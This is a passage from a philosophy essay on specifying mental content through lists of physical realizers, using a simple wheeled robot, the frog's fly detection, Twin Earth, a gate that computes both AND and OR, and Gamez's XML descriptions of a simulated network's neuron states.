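Someone who thinks that content depends closely on the body will expect fewer realizers of this sort. In *Three misconceptions concerning strong embodiment*, Dempsey and Shani argue against the view that radically different bodies could realize the same mental life. They allow that creatures with different bodies might find similar meaning in things at a sufficiently abstract level, but such similarity falls far short of identity. On this view, we could leave the sonar robot off our robot's list, because its content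 would be at most similar. Chrisley's emphasis on embodiment fits this view well. But if the details of a body determine the content of its states, each entry has to describe more of the body, and the list could be incomplete because its entries leave out conditions, even if it leaves out no realizers.

### Differences within one species

Limiting a list to human beings doesn't avoid the problem. In *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, Figdor (2010) borrows the biological term "degeneracy" for cases in which different structures perform the same function. In the brain, this can happen across different people, in one person at different times, or in one person at a single time.

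The main evidence Figdor discusses comes from Price and Friston (2002). They examined brain scans of healthy people doing tasks involving meaning, such as naming pictures, and of patients who performed the same tasks at normal levels despite brain damage. The damage was in areas active in the healthy people, and the patients' scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy people was necessary for the tasks. Scans of individual healthy people also showed active areas missing from the group average. This weakens Bechtel and Mundale's argument from averaging, because averaging removes the differences that would count against them.

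The result is about the ability to do a task, and the patients may have used a different strategy. Figdor notes that if we count reading by sound and reading by meaning as two functions, finding two routes for reading doesn't show multiple realization. Still, a list of what enables people to name pictures would be incomplete if it came only from scans of healthy people.

Brain damage suggests a way to test whether a list is complete. We disable every structure on the list and see whether the person or machine can still do the task. If it can, the list is missing a realizer. But if it can't, the list may still be incomplete. Suppose areas A and B together can do a task, and so can A and C, but our list includes only the first network. Disabling A and B stops the task because both networks need A, so the test doesn't reveal that the second network is missing from the list. Figdor makes the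 same point about measuring degeneracy. Researchers can count how many areas they would have to damage before performance suffers, but the number of networks that can do the task may be higher.

### What a single realizer needs

Suppose we want to describe just one realizer in full. Sydney Shoemaker distinguished core from total realizers in 1981, and Wilson's *Two Views of Realization* (2001) develops the distinction. A core realizer is a state of the part of a system that we most readily identify as playing the crucial causal role. A total realizer is a state of the whole system that includes the core and is sufficient for the property. For example, a strong heart and clogged arteries might be the core realizer of a blood pressure of 120/80, but they don't guarantee that pressure, because it also depends on the rest of the circulatory system. The total realizer doesn't include the person's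 hair colour, which isn't a state of that system, or the oxygen in the air, which Wilson counts as a background condition that the system needs to work.

For our robot, the 1 in the register is the obvious core realizer of "something close on the left". The total realizer depends on which system we take the content to belong to:

| Item | If the system is the controller | If it is the whole robot | If it is the robot and its surroundings |
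| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 1 in the register | core | core | core |
| The program and the processor that runs it | rest of the total realizer | rest of the total realizer | rest of the total realizer |
| The sensors, motors and charged battery | background | rest of the total realizer | rest of the total realizer |
| A floor with enough grip | background | background | rest of the total realizer |
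| The fact that strong infrared light usually comes from surfaces | background | background | rest of the total realizer |

Wilson denies that we can simply decide to count everything outside a system as background. If we could, a single neuron firing could totally realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green, given enough help from the background. So on his view we can't choose the controller just because its list is the shortest. The 1 in our register could realize "something close on the left" in a robot and "the account is overdrawn" in a bank's computer, and an entry that mentioned only the 1 would be far from sufficient for either.

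Wilson therefore thinks that some total realizers extend beyond the individual. An organism's fitness depends on its chances of surviving and reproducing where it lives, so physically identical organisms in different places can differ in fitness. Wilson argues that many mental states also depend on the individual's surroundings. If content depends on what a state achieves in its usual surroundings, as it does on Shea's account, then a complete entry for the robot has to mention the sort of room it works in. But the entry shouldn't require that there actually be a surface on the left, because then the state could never be wrong.

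An author who tries to include everything also risks making each entry too specific. "The battery is at 7.4 volts" helps make an entry sufficient, but the robot works just as well at 7.3 volts, which would need another entry. "The battery has enough charge to turn the wheels" is better because it covers both. In practice, then, a complete entry has to be written largely in rules.

### Abilities and untried circumstances

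A reading concerns only the present, but an ability also concerns what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Similarly, Rescorla and Chalmers hold that a system runs a program only if it *would* make the right transition from every state on every input, including states and inputs that never occur.

Even if we count only the transitions that start with a 1 in the register, our robot has 65,536 possible pairs of readings and a bump switch that is either open or closed, which makes 131,072 statements about what it would do next. At any moment, the robot meets the conditions of at most one of them. Watching it longer would never confirm them all, but the program's few rules imply what should happen in each case, as long as the processor works properly.

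The program doesn't guarantee that the robot turns, though. With a 1 in the register, it still won't turn if the floor is icy, a wheel is loose or someone is holding it. We would usually say that the robot still has the ability on ice but can't use it there. To state the ability exactly, we would have to say in which circumstances the robot would succeed, and the exceptions have exceptions. For example, the robot can't turn on ice unless someone has put studs on its wheels.

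Fodor points out that the laws of sciences such as psychology also have exceptions, which we explain in terms of a more basic science. We could try to remove the exceptions by dividing things into ever narrower kinds, but we would lose the general statement that made the law useful. The same is true of "the robot can turn away from a surface on its left". The usual solution is to add "in normal conditions". This keeps the entry short, but readers need to know what is normal. They can consult the manufacturer's specification for a robot, but there is no such specification for an infant.

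The ability to turn is often the hardest part of a joint list to complete, even though it takes only a line to write.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to restrict which systems the list is meant to cover. David Lewis compared multiple realizability to two apparently conflicting claims, that the winning lottery number is 03 and that it is 61. Both can be true if they are about different weeks. Similarly, one state can realize pain in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim gave this idea a general form, which we can adapt to lists: a system with structure S has content C if and only if it satisfies some entry on the list for S.

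Restricting the range helps with missing conditions as well as missing realizers. If the list applies only to robots built and programmed like ours, we don't need to mention the processor or the wires, because every robot in the range has them. But a reader who doesn't know how the robot is built still needs this information, perhaps from a wiring diagram. We have only moved it from the list to the description of the range. We also can no longer say what our robot has in common with the sonar robot if both represent something close on the left.

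We could restrict the list further, to one machine at one time. At noon, the robot is in exactly one complete physical state, so if it has the content then, a full description of that state is a complete list of the realizers that occur at noon. But the same description would also be a complete list for everything else the robot represents at noon, and it wouldn't cover the robot a second later. If we instead want to include all the states that *would* give the robot the content, given its structure at noon, we need a rule again. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that this might be hard even for one person because, for all we know, many different neural states could realize the same belief in that person, even if we hold the brain's wiring fixed as it is at one instant.

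Another repair is to describe the states less finely, so that one entry covers many of them. The entry "the register holds 1" already does this, since it ignores exact voltages. If the circuit reads any voltage below 0.8 volts as 0 and any above 2 volts as 1, that entry covers infinitely many voltages. But we then can't say what a voltage between those thresholds represents, and a faulty chip might produce one.

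An engineer chose the level for our robot, but nobody chose one for brains. Moving to a more detailed level doesn't always help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Bickle argued that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chemical pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones, although their brains look very different. Aizawa replied that the proteins in the pathway also differ between species. Figdor mentions the neuroscientist Richard Henson's proposal to define the right level as the one where each function has exactly one structure, and to test the resulting pairs by experiment. This may be a sensible research strategy, but a list with one entry then results partly from how we chose the level. Picking the level that gives the shortest list would be just as tempting for a trained neural network, where no engineer assigned functions to the parts.

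The most ambitious repair is to list functional kinds, which are kinds of state defined by their causes and effects. Putnam proposed that pain is such a state, which mammals and octopuses could share despite their different brains. For our robot, the entry might be "it is in a state that a high left reading produces and that makes it turn right". This single entry covers a register, a mechanical switch or a valve in a water tank, so it replaces Fodor's endless series of materials. It also fits Chrisley's view that successful specifications need computational concepts.

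But the entry still mentions a reading. Putnam assumed that the physical form of the sense organs and motor organs had already been specified, and defined only the states between them by their role. If "high left reading" means a high infrared reading, the sonar robot is still missing from the list. If it means any reading that indicates something close, the entry uses the content it is supposed to specify. If it means a high reading from any sensor, the list might be complete but would no longer be sound, because a toy that turns right when someone claps on its left would satisfy the entry, and we have no reason to think that the toy represents a surface. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, calls the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that don't have them "liberalism", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names this as the usual charge against functionalism.

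We also learn less about each machine from a functional entry. Colin Klein has pointed out that most discoveries about brittle steel don't apply to brittle glass. Similarly, someone who knew only that a robot satisfied our functional entry would have to open it up to find out whether a flat battery, a leaking pipe or a rusty spring could make it forget the box on its left.

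## Can a realizer list tell one content from another?

Even a sound and complete list may fail to discriminate between two contents, because both may have the same realizers. We can only require lists to discriminate between contents that some system in the range can have. The small wheeled robot can't represent that it is Tuesday or that gold is expensive, so both contents have the same empty list, but nobody would try to specify either one for this robot.

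When two plausible contents for the robot seem to share a list, the entries may be incomplete. The entries may also be fine, but the theory of content behind them may be too weak to decide between the two contents. Or it may be a mistake to assume that there is a single content. Rewriting the list helps only if the entries are incomplete.

### Flies, food and small dark things

A frog shoots its tongue at flies and also at pellets and other small dark things that move past it. In the simplified version that Shea discusses, each cell in an array in the frog's eye makes the tongue dart to one place, and the cells inhibit each other so only one can do this at a time. One of these cells makes the tongue dart to a place just in front of the frog. A list for "there is a fly in that place" might have one joint entry, that this cell is firing and that its firing makes the tongue dart there. The same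 entry fits "there is food in that place" and "there is a small dark moving thing in that place".

We can't determine what the firing represents by choosing the condition it makes most probable. For any conditions F and G and any state S, P(F or G | S) ≥ P(F | S). "There is a fly or a pellet" is therefore at least as probable as "there is a fly", and the rule would favour adding ever more alternatives.

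Many philosophers who discuss the frog hold a teleological theory but disagree about what the frog represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on such theories, content depends at least partly on functions. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, arranges the candidate contents in an order that Karen Neander pointed out. The frog detects small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food.

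Neander prefers the low end of this order. A frog that snaps at a pellet isn't malfunctioning, so it seems strange to say that it has made a mistake. But the pattern of light on the frog's retina is lower still, and hardly anyone thinks that frogs represent their own retinas. Ruth Millikan prefers the high end, because snapping benefits the frog only if there is food. Neander objects with the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. The chase helps him reproduce only if she is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's approach the male seems to misrepresent a female that a bat is about to eat.

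Shea rules out "small dark moving thing" because an object's being nutritious helps keep a frog alive, but its being small and dark doesn't. This leaves both "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and Shea doesn't think a system as simple as the frog's supports a distinction between them. Perhaps the firing has both contents, or perhaps it has one definite content that no phrase of ours picks out exactly, because our words are too precise.

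That last possibility would favor Chrisley's approach. If neither phrase states the content, a list doesn't have to distinguish between them, and it may refer to the content better than either phrase does. Shea thinks this is unlikely for the frog but may be true of other contents, such as locations. If so, the best candidates would be systems like Chrisley and Holland's network, which has codes for places in a grid.

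Bergman argues that the indeterminacy is real, so a theory is right to predict it. The main evidence is that Neander and Millikan disagree about what the right answer would look like, as well as how to reach it. This is suggestive, but people also disagree about questions that have answers, and Neander and Millikan may want content to explain different things. Still, indeterminacy isn't always a defect. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts it as a problem only where science and common sense warrant a single content, and it is doubtful that they do for the frog.

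A theory can leave a state's content indeterminate and still rule some contents out. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls the set of contents that a theory allows for a state its "indeterminacy profile". The frog's profile might include flies and food but not pellets, since catching pellets never helped its ancestors. A realizer list can specify a profile if we read it as "the contents that the frog has in virtue of this" and not as "the content". On Bergman's view, the mistake was to assume that the state had to have just one content.

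The wheeled robot has a similar problem telling near surfaces from pale ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that a surface with reflectance ρ at a distance *d* produces a reading of *k*ρ/*d*², where *k* is a constant, up to the maximum of 255. A surface that reflects four times as much light will then produce the same reading at twice the distance. So a white wall eight centimetres away can produce the same reading of 200 as a black wall three centimetres away, if it reflects about seven times as much light. Real sensors also respond to the material in front of them. K-Team used ordinary white paper for one test of its small wheeled robot, the Khepera II, but used paper that reflects infrared light to find the sensors' maximum capability.

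No entry about readings and registers can distinguish "there is a surface within five centimetres" from "there is a surface that looks bright in infrared". A theory based only on correlations can't distinguish them satisfactorily either, because infrared brightness correlates better with the register's 1 but matters less for avoiding collisions. Shea's theory favours nearness, because nearness makes a collision likely. But it doesn't determine whether the represented distance is five centimetres or six, and for a robot with one threshold there is probably no answer.

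### Conditions that always hold together

Suppose an engineer builds the robot for corridors. The robot is 12 centimetres wide, the corridors are 60 centimetres wide, and it drives parallel to the walls until it has to turn. The gaps on its two sides therefore add up to 48 centimetres, so the left wall is within 5 centimetres exactly when at least 43 centimetres are free on the right. If the robot needs 43 centimetres to turn, "something close on the left" and "room to turn right" are true on exactly the same occasions.

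Any state of the robot correlates equally well with both conditions, so a theory that relies on correlations has to give them the same realizers, and observing the robot for longer wouldn't help. The contents are different, because if someone left a box in the corridor, there could be a wall close on the left but no room on the right.

Fodor argued that natural selection faces the same difficulty. He thought that if all the small dark things frogs ever met had been flies, selection couldn't have favoured catching flies over catching small dark things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them causes anything. The colour of these things doesn't explain why catching them kept frogs alive. So the problem is with theories that consider only how often conditions occur together, not with the list.

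In some cases no change of surroundings could separate the conditions. Egan includes "undetached fly part" among the candidates for what the frog represents. A fly is present exactly when a part still attached to a fly is present. People can distinguish the two because they can count flies and ask whether two parts belong to the same fly. The frog's tongue-dart system does nothing like this, so it would be a mistake to demand a list that distinguishes these contents for the frog.

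### Identical robots in different buildings

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth both use the word "water", but they refer to different liquids, even if neither knows any chemistry. Other philosophers extended Putnam's example from the meanings of words to the contents of thoughts. If they are right, two people can be the same on the inside but have thoughts with different contents.

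The human twins can't be exact duplicates, because our bodies are largely made of water. This problem doesn't arise for robots. Suppose the walls of another building have a coating that absorbs infrared light, and infrared lamps mark the staircases. An engineer there builds an exact copy of our robot, intending it to avoid stairs. When a lamp on the left raises the left reading above 200, the program writes a 1 and the robot turns right, which stops it from falling.

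On Shea's account, the 1 in our robot represents that a surface is close on its left, and the 1 in the copy represents that stairs are there. A list that mentions only readings, the register, the motors and the ability to turn doesn't distinguish these contents. If the range includes both robots, the list is also unsound for both contents. For example, the copy has every state on the list for "surface" but doesn't represent a surface, so those states aren't sufficient for that content.

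The fault is therefore in the entries, which leave out something the content depends on. We can add "the robot works in rooms where strong infrared light usually comes from surfaces, and someone built it to avoid them" to one list, and a matching condition about stairs to the other. The lists then differ, and the robot can still be wrong about a lamp, because the added condition concerns only its usual surroundings.

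We could give both robots the same, more general content, such as "there is something to keep away from on the left", but that content would still depend on the surroundings. Egan makes this point about "edgedows", which cover both edges and shadows, noting that a third planet might need a still more general content. In a third building, the lamps might mark charging points on the opposite wall, so that turning right takes the robot towards what it needs. "Something to keep away from" would then be wrong too. Content that covered every possible building would be too general to tell us much.

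A philosopher who thinks that content depends only on what is inside the robot will see no problem here, because on that view the two robots have the same content and so should have the same list.

### One gate, two computations

A single device can carry out two computations at once, even under strict rules about which physical systems count as computers. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6 volts) or high (7 to 10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. The table shows the results of writing these voltages as digits in two different ways. The order of the inputs makes no difference.

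| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high both count as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the fourth column, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Putnam's argument that a rock could have a register relied on labels that someone assigns to the rock's states after they occur. Here the groupings are fixed voltage ranges, and the gate would follow both patterns whatever inputs it received. Shagrir calls computing both functions at once "simultaneous implementation".

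Larger devices can do the same. With one more gate of a similar kind, the device adds two binary digits if only high counts as 1, but works as two OR gates if medium also counts as 1. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND on both groupings. When both of its inputs are medium, its output counts as 0 on one grouping and 1 on the other, so "the AND gate outputs 1" is both true and false of the device until we choose a grouping.

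Suppose we put one detector at the front of the wheeled robot's left side and another at the back, and connect both to the gate in the table. "The gate outputs 1" could then appear on a list for "something is very close at both ends of my left side" or on one for "something is at least fairly close at one end". Writing the entries in volts makes the difference clear, because the first content needs a high output and the second needs a medium or high one. The original entry is faulty because it doesn't specify which voltages count as a 1.

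Shagrir's conclusion would be much worse for content realization. The same gate may count as an AND gate when it does one job and as an OR gate when it does another, and Shagrir argues that the contents of its states determine which computation counts. If high represents oranges and the other two levels represent apples, it is an AND gate. But Chrisley argued that a successful specification of nonconceptual content must use computational concepts. If Shagrir is right, such a specification would be circular, because we would need to know the content to tell which computation the machine performs.

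In Shagrir's own terms, content affects only whether AND counts as *the* computation a device performs, not whether the device implements an AND gate. A list can therefore avoid the problem by naming the grouping it uses, or by describing the gate by all three levels without mentioning AND or OR. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst both proposed identifying computations at a more basic level like this. Shagrir objects that a gate with two levels and a gate with three would then never compute the same thing, even if engineers used them interchangeably. That is a serious problem for a theory of computation, but a realizer list can have an entry for each kind of gate.

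We can also get AND and OR from a gate with only two levels by swapping the labels 0 and 1. *From Maps to Metabolism (2026)* uses a gate like this to argue that what any logical system computes depends on an observer's choice of labels. This is too sweeping, because some functions stay the same when we swap the labels, as Fresco, Copeland and Wolf point out in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*. For example, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 computes negation either way. Swapping the labels also doesn't affect a list written in volts, since the voltages stay the same.

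Fresco and colleagues don't think the indeterminacy needs a solution. They speculate that brains might exploit it by using one structure for several purposes. The robot could do this too. If we connected the gate to a horn that sounds only when the output is high, and to a brake that comes on when the output is medium or high, the robot would use both contents, so it would be wrong to ask which one the gate really carries. The two contents would still have different lists, because a medium output realizes only one of the contents.

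### Adding to the entries

Information about a robot's usual surroundings distinguishes the robot that avoids walls from the copy that avoids stairs. It doesn't help with the corridor robot, because the width of the corridors links the two conditions.

We could test the corridor robot counterfactually, changing one condition and keeping the other the same. Suppose we put a box 20 centimetres from its right side, which leaves no room to turn but is too far away to raise the right reading to 100. When the robot nears the left wall, the program still writes a 1 and the robot turns into the box. If we then remove the left wall and leave plenty of room on the right, the program doesn't write a 1. The register responds to the wall, so "something close on the left" seems to be the right content.

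But the same kind of test counts against that content too. A lamp makes the program write a 1 when there is no surface, and a dark enough surface doesn't, even when it is close. If the register represents what it responds to, it represents strong infrared light, and the robot isn't mistaken about the lamp. Neander accepts a similar conclusion about the frog and the pellet. Anyone who uses the test to argue that the register represents the wall rather than the room on the right has to explain why the test doesn't also show that it represents the light rather than the wall.

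Better sensors can change the result. According to K-Team, the Khepera's proximity reading is the difference between ambient and reflected light, so a steady lamp should have much less effect on it. On such a robot, the test would favour a surface over a lamp as the content, but it still wouldn't distinguish a near surface from a shiny one further away.

Appealing to the task the state serves avoids this difficulty, because surfaces cause collisions and light doesn't. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to show that this approach can go wrong. Kimus like the red of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. No living kimu has met a snorf, and it seems odd to say that kimus represent where the snorfs aren't. Shea accepts this result for creatures as simple as the frog in the example, and suspects we resist it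 only because we imagine the kimus enjoying the view.

The corridor robot is harder for this approach. The wall explains why driving on would be risky, and the room on the right explains why turning is safe. Shea notes that causal explanations usually omit background conditions, such as normal gravity in the frog's case, and we might treat the room as one. But an engineer whose earlier robots kept getting stuck might think the room matters most.

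Tasks can also help us interpret the gate, although looking at what it controls isn't always enough. Gualtiero Piccinini proposed looking at a system's immediate effects, such as the movements of a robot arm. Shagrir replies that if the arm can move a lot, a little or not at all, we can group its movements in two ways, just as we grouped the voltages.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) argue in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* that what a system computes depends on what its behaviour evolved to do. They imagine a kind of plankton with two light sensors. It drifts if neither sensor receives light, swims upwards if both receive bright light, and swims sideways in every other case. If this behaviour evolved because it brings the plankton to food near the surface, only swimming upwards serves that purpose, and the plankton computes AND. If it evolved because it spreads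 the plankton out when many competitors are nearby, swimming upwards or sideways serves the purpose, and the plankton computes OR.

This works well if the plankton has only one of these tasks. Fresco and colleagues allow that it could evolve to have both, in which case a list would have to add "while looking for food" or "while avoiding competitors" to its entries. Shagrir also doubts that looking further away will always settle the matter without an appeal to content. For instance, a medium arm movement might reach small apples, and we would then have to decide whether small apples count.

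Comparing whole sets of lists is a more promising use of the machine's own states. Shea proposes that when a system has several mutually exclusive states that lead to different behaviour, we should usually give those states different contents. "Something close" would be a poor choice for both 1 and 2 in our robot's register, because it wouldn't explain why the robot turns right in one case and left in the other. "Something close on the left" and "something close on the right" would explain it. A list for 1 alone gives us much less reason to prefer the more specific content.

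Contents also have to fit together across a system. Shea illustrates this with a task in which monkeys judge the main colour of moving dots. One brain state might represent either that most of the dots are red or that red covers most of the area. Another state represents what the reward depends on, which might be the number of dots or the area. If one state represents number and the other represents area, together they don't explain the monkeys' choice well.

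We can apply this to four states of our robot: a high left reading, a high right reading, and the register's 1 and 2. If each could be about either surfaces or light, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the contents. Fourteen of these mix surfaces and light, and we can reject them because they make it hard to see how one state leads to another. In the other two, all four states are about surfaces or all four are about light. Adding more states would rule out more mixtures, but these two would always remain, so we still have to look outside the robot to choose between them.

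### Lowering the threshold

Even when two contents have different complete lists, an author who tries to make a list more complete may start to confuse the two contents. The robot's perceptual entry, "the left reading is above 200 and the right reading is below 100", covers 5,500 pairs of readings but misses the end of a turn. If the author lowers the left threshold from 200 to 150 to catch more of the turn, the entry gains 50 possible left readings, from 151 to 200, and therefore 50 × 100 = 5,000 pairs.

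Whether the added states belong on the list depends on the register's value. The program always writes a 1 to the register for the original 5,500 pairs, but leaves it unchanged for the added pairs. With those pairs the register may hold 0, 1 or 2, which makes 15,000 combined states. If it holds 1, the robot is finishing its turn away from something on its left. If it holds 0, the robot is driving straight ahead and hasn't yet reacted to the surface. If it holds 2, the robot is turning left, as it does when something is close on its right.

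So the lower threshold adds 5,000 states that realize the content and 10,000 that don't. Half of those 10,000 would suit a list for "the way is clear", and half a list for "something close on the right". A reader who found the robot in one of these states couldn't tell from the lists which content it had.

The table gives counts of the states just after the program has run, assuming the same 15,600 realizers as before, each with a left reading of at least 100 and a 1 in the register.

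| Left reading in the entry | States covered | Realizers covered | Other states covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 200 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 0 |
| above 150 | 20,500 | 10,500 | 10,000 |
| 100 or above | 35,800 | 15,600 | 20,200 |

With the threshold lowered to 150, the entry covers 67 percent of the realizers instead of 35 percent, but 49 percent of the states it covers are wrongly included. These figures count each possible state once, so they don't measure how often a reader would be misled. The robot can pass through states with a 0 in the register whenever it approaches a wall on its left, but it would rarely be in states with a 2.

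A wrong state here is one in which the robot lacks the content, whether or not the content is true. A white wall nine centimetres away might produce a left reading of 158. If the register then holds 1, the robot may well represent the wall as close, and the state belongs on the list even though the robot is mistaken.

The definitions don't force us to choose between completeness and discrimination. If every entry on a list realizes C and we add another realizer of C, every entry still realizes C. Changing the list also doesn't affect whether C and D have the same realizers. The trouble arises because the new threshold adds a whole block of readings at once, and that block contains both kinds of state. If the entry also requires a 1 in the register, the author can lower the threshold to 100 and cover all 15,600 realizers without including any wrong states.

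This solution depends on knowing about the register. An author who could observe only the readings would have to miss some cases or include some wrong ones. In larger machines, approximation is hard to avoid even with full access. The *Khepera User Manual* lists eight proximity sensors, each with a 10-bit value, which gives 2⁸⁰ or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations before counting memory. That is too many to judge one at a time, so an author has to use rules that cover many states at once. In a trained network, it may also be unclear which state acts as the register, and a single unit may help represent several contents.

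## Lists made from a robot's neural network: David Gamez's descriptions of machine states

Anyone can write a list for the small wheeled robot by hand, because its program shows what the register does, but it is harder to tell what the states of a trained network do. In doctoral research finished in 2008, David Gamez described the states of a network of 17,544 simulated neurons, using a procedure that a computer could largely carry out by itself. He wanted to predict what such a machine experiences, if anything. Gamez thought precise descriptions of this kind would also be a good foundation for Chrisley's methods, including content realization. The procedure works out what each state represents before considering whether the state is conscious, so we can judge the lists as specifications of content without first deciding whether the network has experiences.

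### Finding out what a neuron represents

Gamez defines a mental state as a state of whatever part of a system someone is examining for consciousness. If researchers examined a liver, its states would count as mental. The definition only specifies where to look, which is useful for a machine that has no brain. Researchers could examine the 1s and 0s in its memory or the voltages of its simulated neurons. For the robot's network, Gamez treated the firing of a single neuron as a mental state.

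A *representational* mental state is one with a functional or effective connection to other mental states, or to the data entering or leaving the system. A functional connection is any statistical relationship, whatever explains it, and an effective connection is a causal one. Gamez accepts that a stone has representations by this definition, since it vibrates when someone hits it. People have a vast repertoire of states that respond to light, whereas stones have almost none. Ramsey's complaint about treating every reliable response as a representation clearly applies here, but the definition has the advantage that a program can apply it.

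The obvious way to find such states is to present many stimuli and record what changes inside, as neuroscientists do with electrodes. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a unit in a person's temporal lobe that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton. A full set of tests would have to range from points and edges to faces and houses, combined with sounds and movements, and would soon become unmanageable. In a simulated network, however, researchers can set the input neurons directly and read every internal state.

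Gamez did this by making input neurons fire at random and measuring how much information each internal neuron shared with each of them. Let *x* be 1 if the input neuron X fires in a given time step and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be the same for the internal neuron Y. Their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ),

where the sum covers the four combinations of *x* and *y*. It is zero if knowing whether X fired tells us nothing about whether Y fired. If X fires in 20 percent of the steps and Y always matches it, the mutual information is 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.8 × log₂ 1.25, or about 0.72 bits, the most that was possible in Gamez's tests.

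Signals take time to cross a network, so Gamez also compared Y with X's activity several steps earlier. Mutual information doesn't show causation, because a third neuron might drive both X and Y. But during the tests Gamez switched off all other sources of noise, so a neuron whose activity matched X's a few steps later was probably responding to X.

### Why the list is in XML

Gamez shared Chrisley's worry that human language misdescribes infants, animals and machines, and he also had practical objections to describing machine states in prose. Describing each state separately leaves out how the states are related. If a machine has one state that responds to red and another that responds to cubes, we might say that it represents a red cube if it integrates the two, and redness and a cube separately if it doesn't. There could also be millions of active states at any moment, and a prose description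 of them would be too long and tedious to read.

The vocabulary of physics is also awkward to use. Describing a command that moves an eye would require describing the eye and then specifying its movement relative to a frame of reference, which is much harder than writing "eye movement." Gamez therefore gave each state both a human and a physical description where possible, and warned readers to treat the human one with caution.

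The descriptions go into a file in XML, a format that puts each piece of information between a pair of labels. Entries can contain other entries, and both people and programs can read them. Here is a shortened entry for an invented neuron:

```xml
<mental_state>
  <firing_neuron>412</firing_neuron>
  <cluster type="phi" amount="81"/>
  <representations>
    <input neuron="3077" mutual_information="0.94">
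      <human_description>red / blue visual input</human_description>
      <physical_description>700 / 450 nm light</physical_description>
    </input>
    <output neuron="16" mutual_information="0.88">
      <human_description>eye position / command</human_description>
    </output>
  </representations>
  <phenomenal_predictions tononi="0" aleksander="0.88" metzinger="81"/>
</mental_state>
```

Neuron 412 is firing. It shares information with input neuron 3077, which responds to light at one place in the view, and with output neuron 16, which helps set the eye's position. The values are fractions of the 0.72-bit maximum. The "cluster" line shows how closely the neuron works with others, and the last line gives the amount of consciousness three theories predict for it.

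Each file covers every neuron firing at one time step, so it maps states to contents, the reverse of a realizer list. We can make a realizer list by searching the results for every internal neuron that shares information with neuron 3077.

The format has no entries for abilities, though Chrisley's definition allows them and the wheeled robot needed them. But each file names its source files, which include the network, so a reader can run the network and see what it does. In Chrisley's terms, Gamez supplied an ability instantiation along with the list.

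### The network that moved SIMNOS's eye

SIMNOS is a physics-based simulation of CRONOS, a humanoid robot that Gamez describes as closely based on the human skeleton and muscles. In these experiments, only SIMNOS's eye could move, and it could see a red cube or a blue cube, but not both at once. The network had ten layers and 698,625 connections. Gamez named some of the layers after parts of the brain, but only because those parts had inspired the layers' functions.

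| Layer | Neurons | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision Input | 8,192 | half receives red from the eye, half blue |
| Red Sensorimotor | 4,096 | combines red input with eye commands |
| Blue Sensorimotor | 4,096 | combines blue input with eye commands |
| Motor Cortex | 400 | picks an eye position at random and holds it |
| Motor Integration | 25 | has one neuron for each combination of pan and tilt |
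| Eye Pan and Eye Tilt | 5 each | pass on the two parts of the command |
| Motor Output | 675 | controls SIMNOS's muscles |
| Emotion | 25 | becomes active after red and stops after blue |
| Inhibition | 25 | blocks vision and movement |

During 50 seconds of simulated training, the network moved the eye at random and learned which positions brought which colour into view. After training, a blue cube in view silenced Emotion, which let Inhibition become active and cut the network off from the eye. Motor Cortex went on selecting positions. For each one, the learned connections activated the neurons in Red or Blue Sensorimotor that would probably fire if the eye moved there. Gamez calls this "imagination". When a position activated Red Sensorimotor, Emotion became active again and suppressed Inhibition, and the eye moved.

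Gamez compared the network with and without this circuit in five pairs of runs, each lasting 100 simulated seconds. The blue half of Vision Input was much less active when the circuit was working. Gamez admits that a simple reflex that turned the eye away from blue might have done as well.

To find the visual representations, Gamez fired a random fifth of the neurons in the Vision Input layer at each of about 10,000 steps. A program then calculated the mutual information between each input neuron and each neuron in five other layers, at delays of up to five steps, and discarded values below 0.1. This took several days. Gamez repeated the procedure with the Motor Integration layer, allowing delays of up to twelve steps.

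Red and Blue Sensorimotor shared close to the maximum amount of information with Vision Input. Emotion, Inhibition and Motor Output shared nothing above the threshold. In the second test, Eye Pan and Eye Tilt came close to the maximum after one step. Red and Blue Sensorimotor responded most strongly after twelve steps, as expected, because signals from Motor Integration take eleven steps to reach them and one more to have an effect. Motor Output averaged only 0.01, but just 10 of its 675 neurons receive eye commands. The procedure recovered several facts Gamez already knew about the wiring, which suggests that it would be useful on a network whose wiring was harder to interpret.

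### Judging the entries

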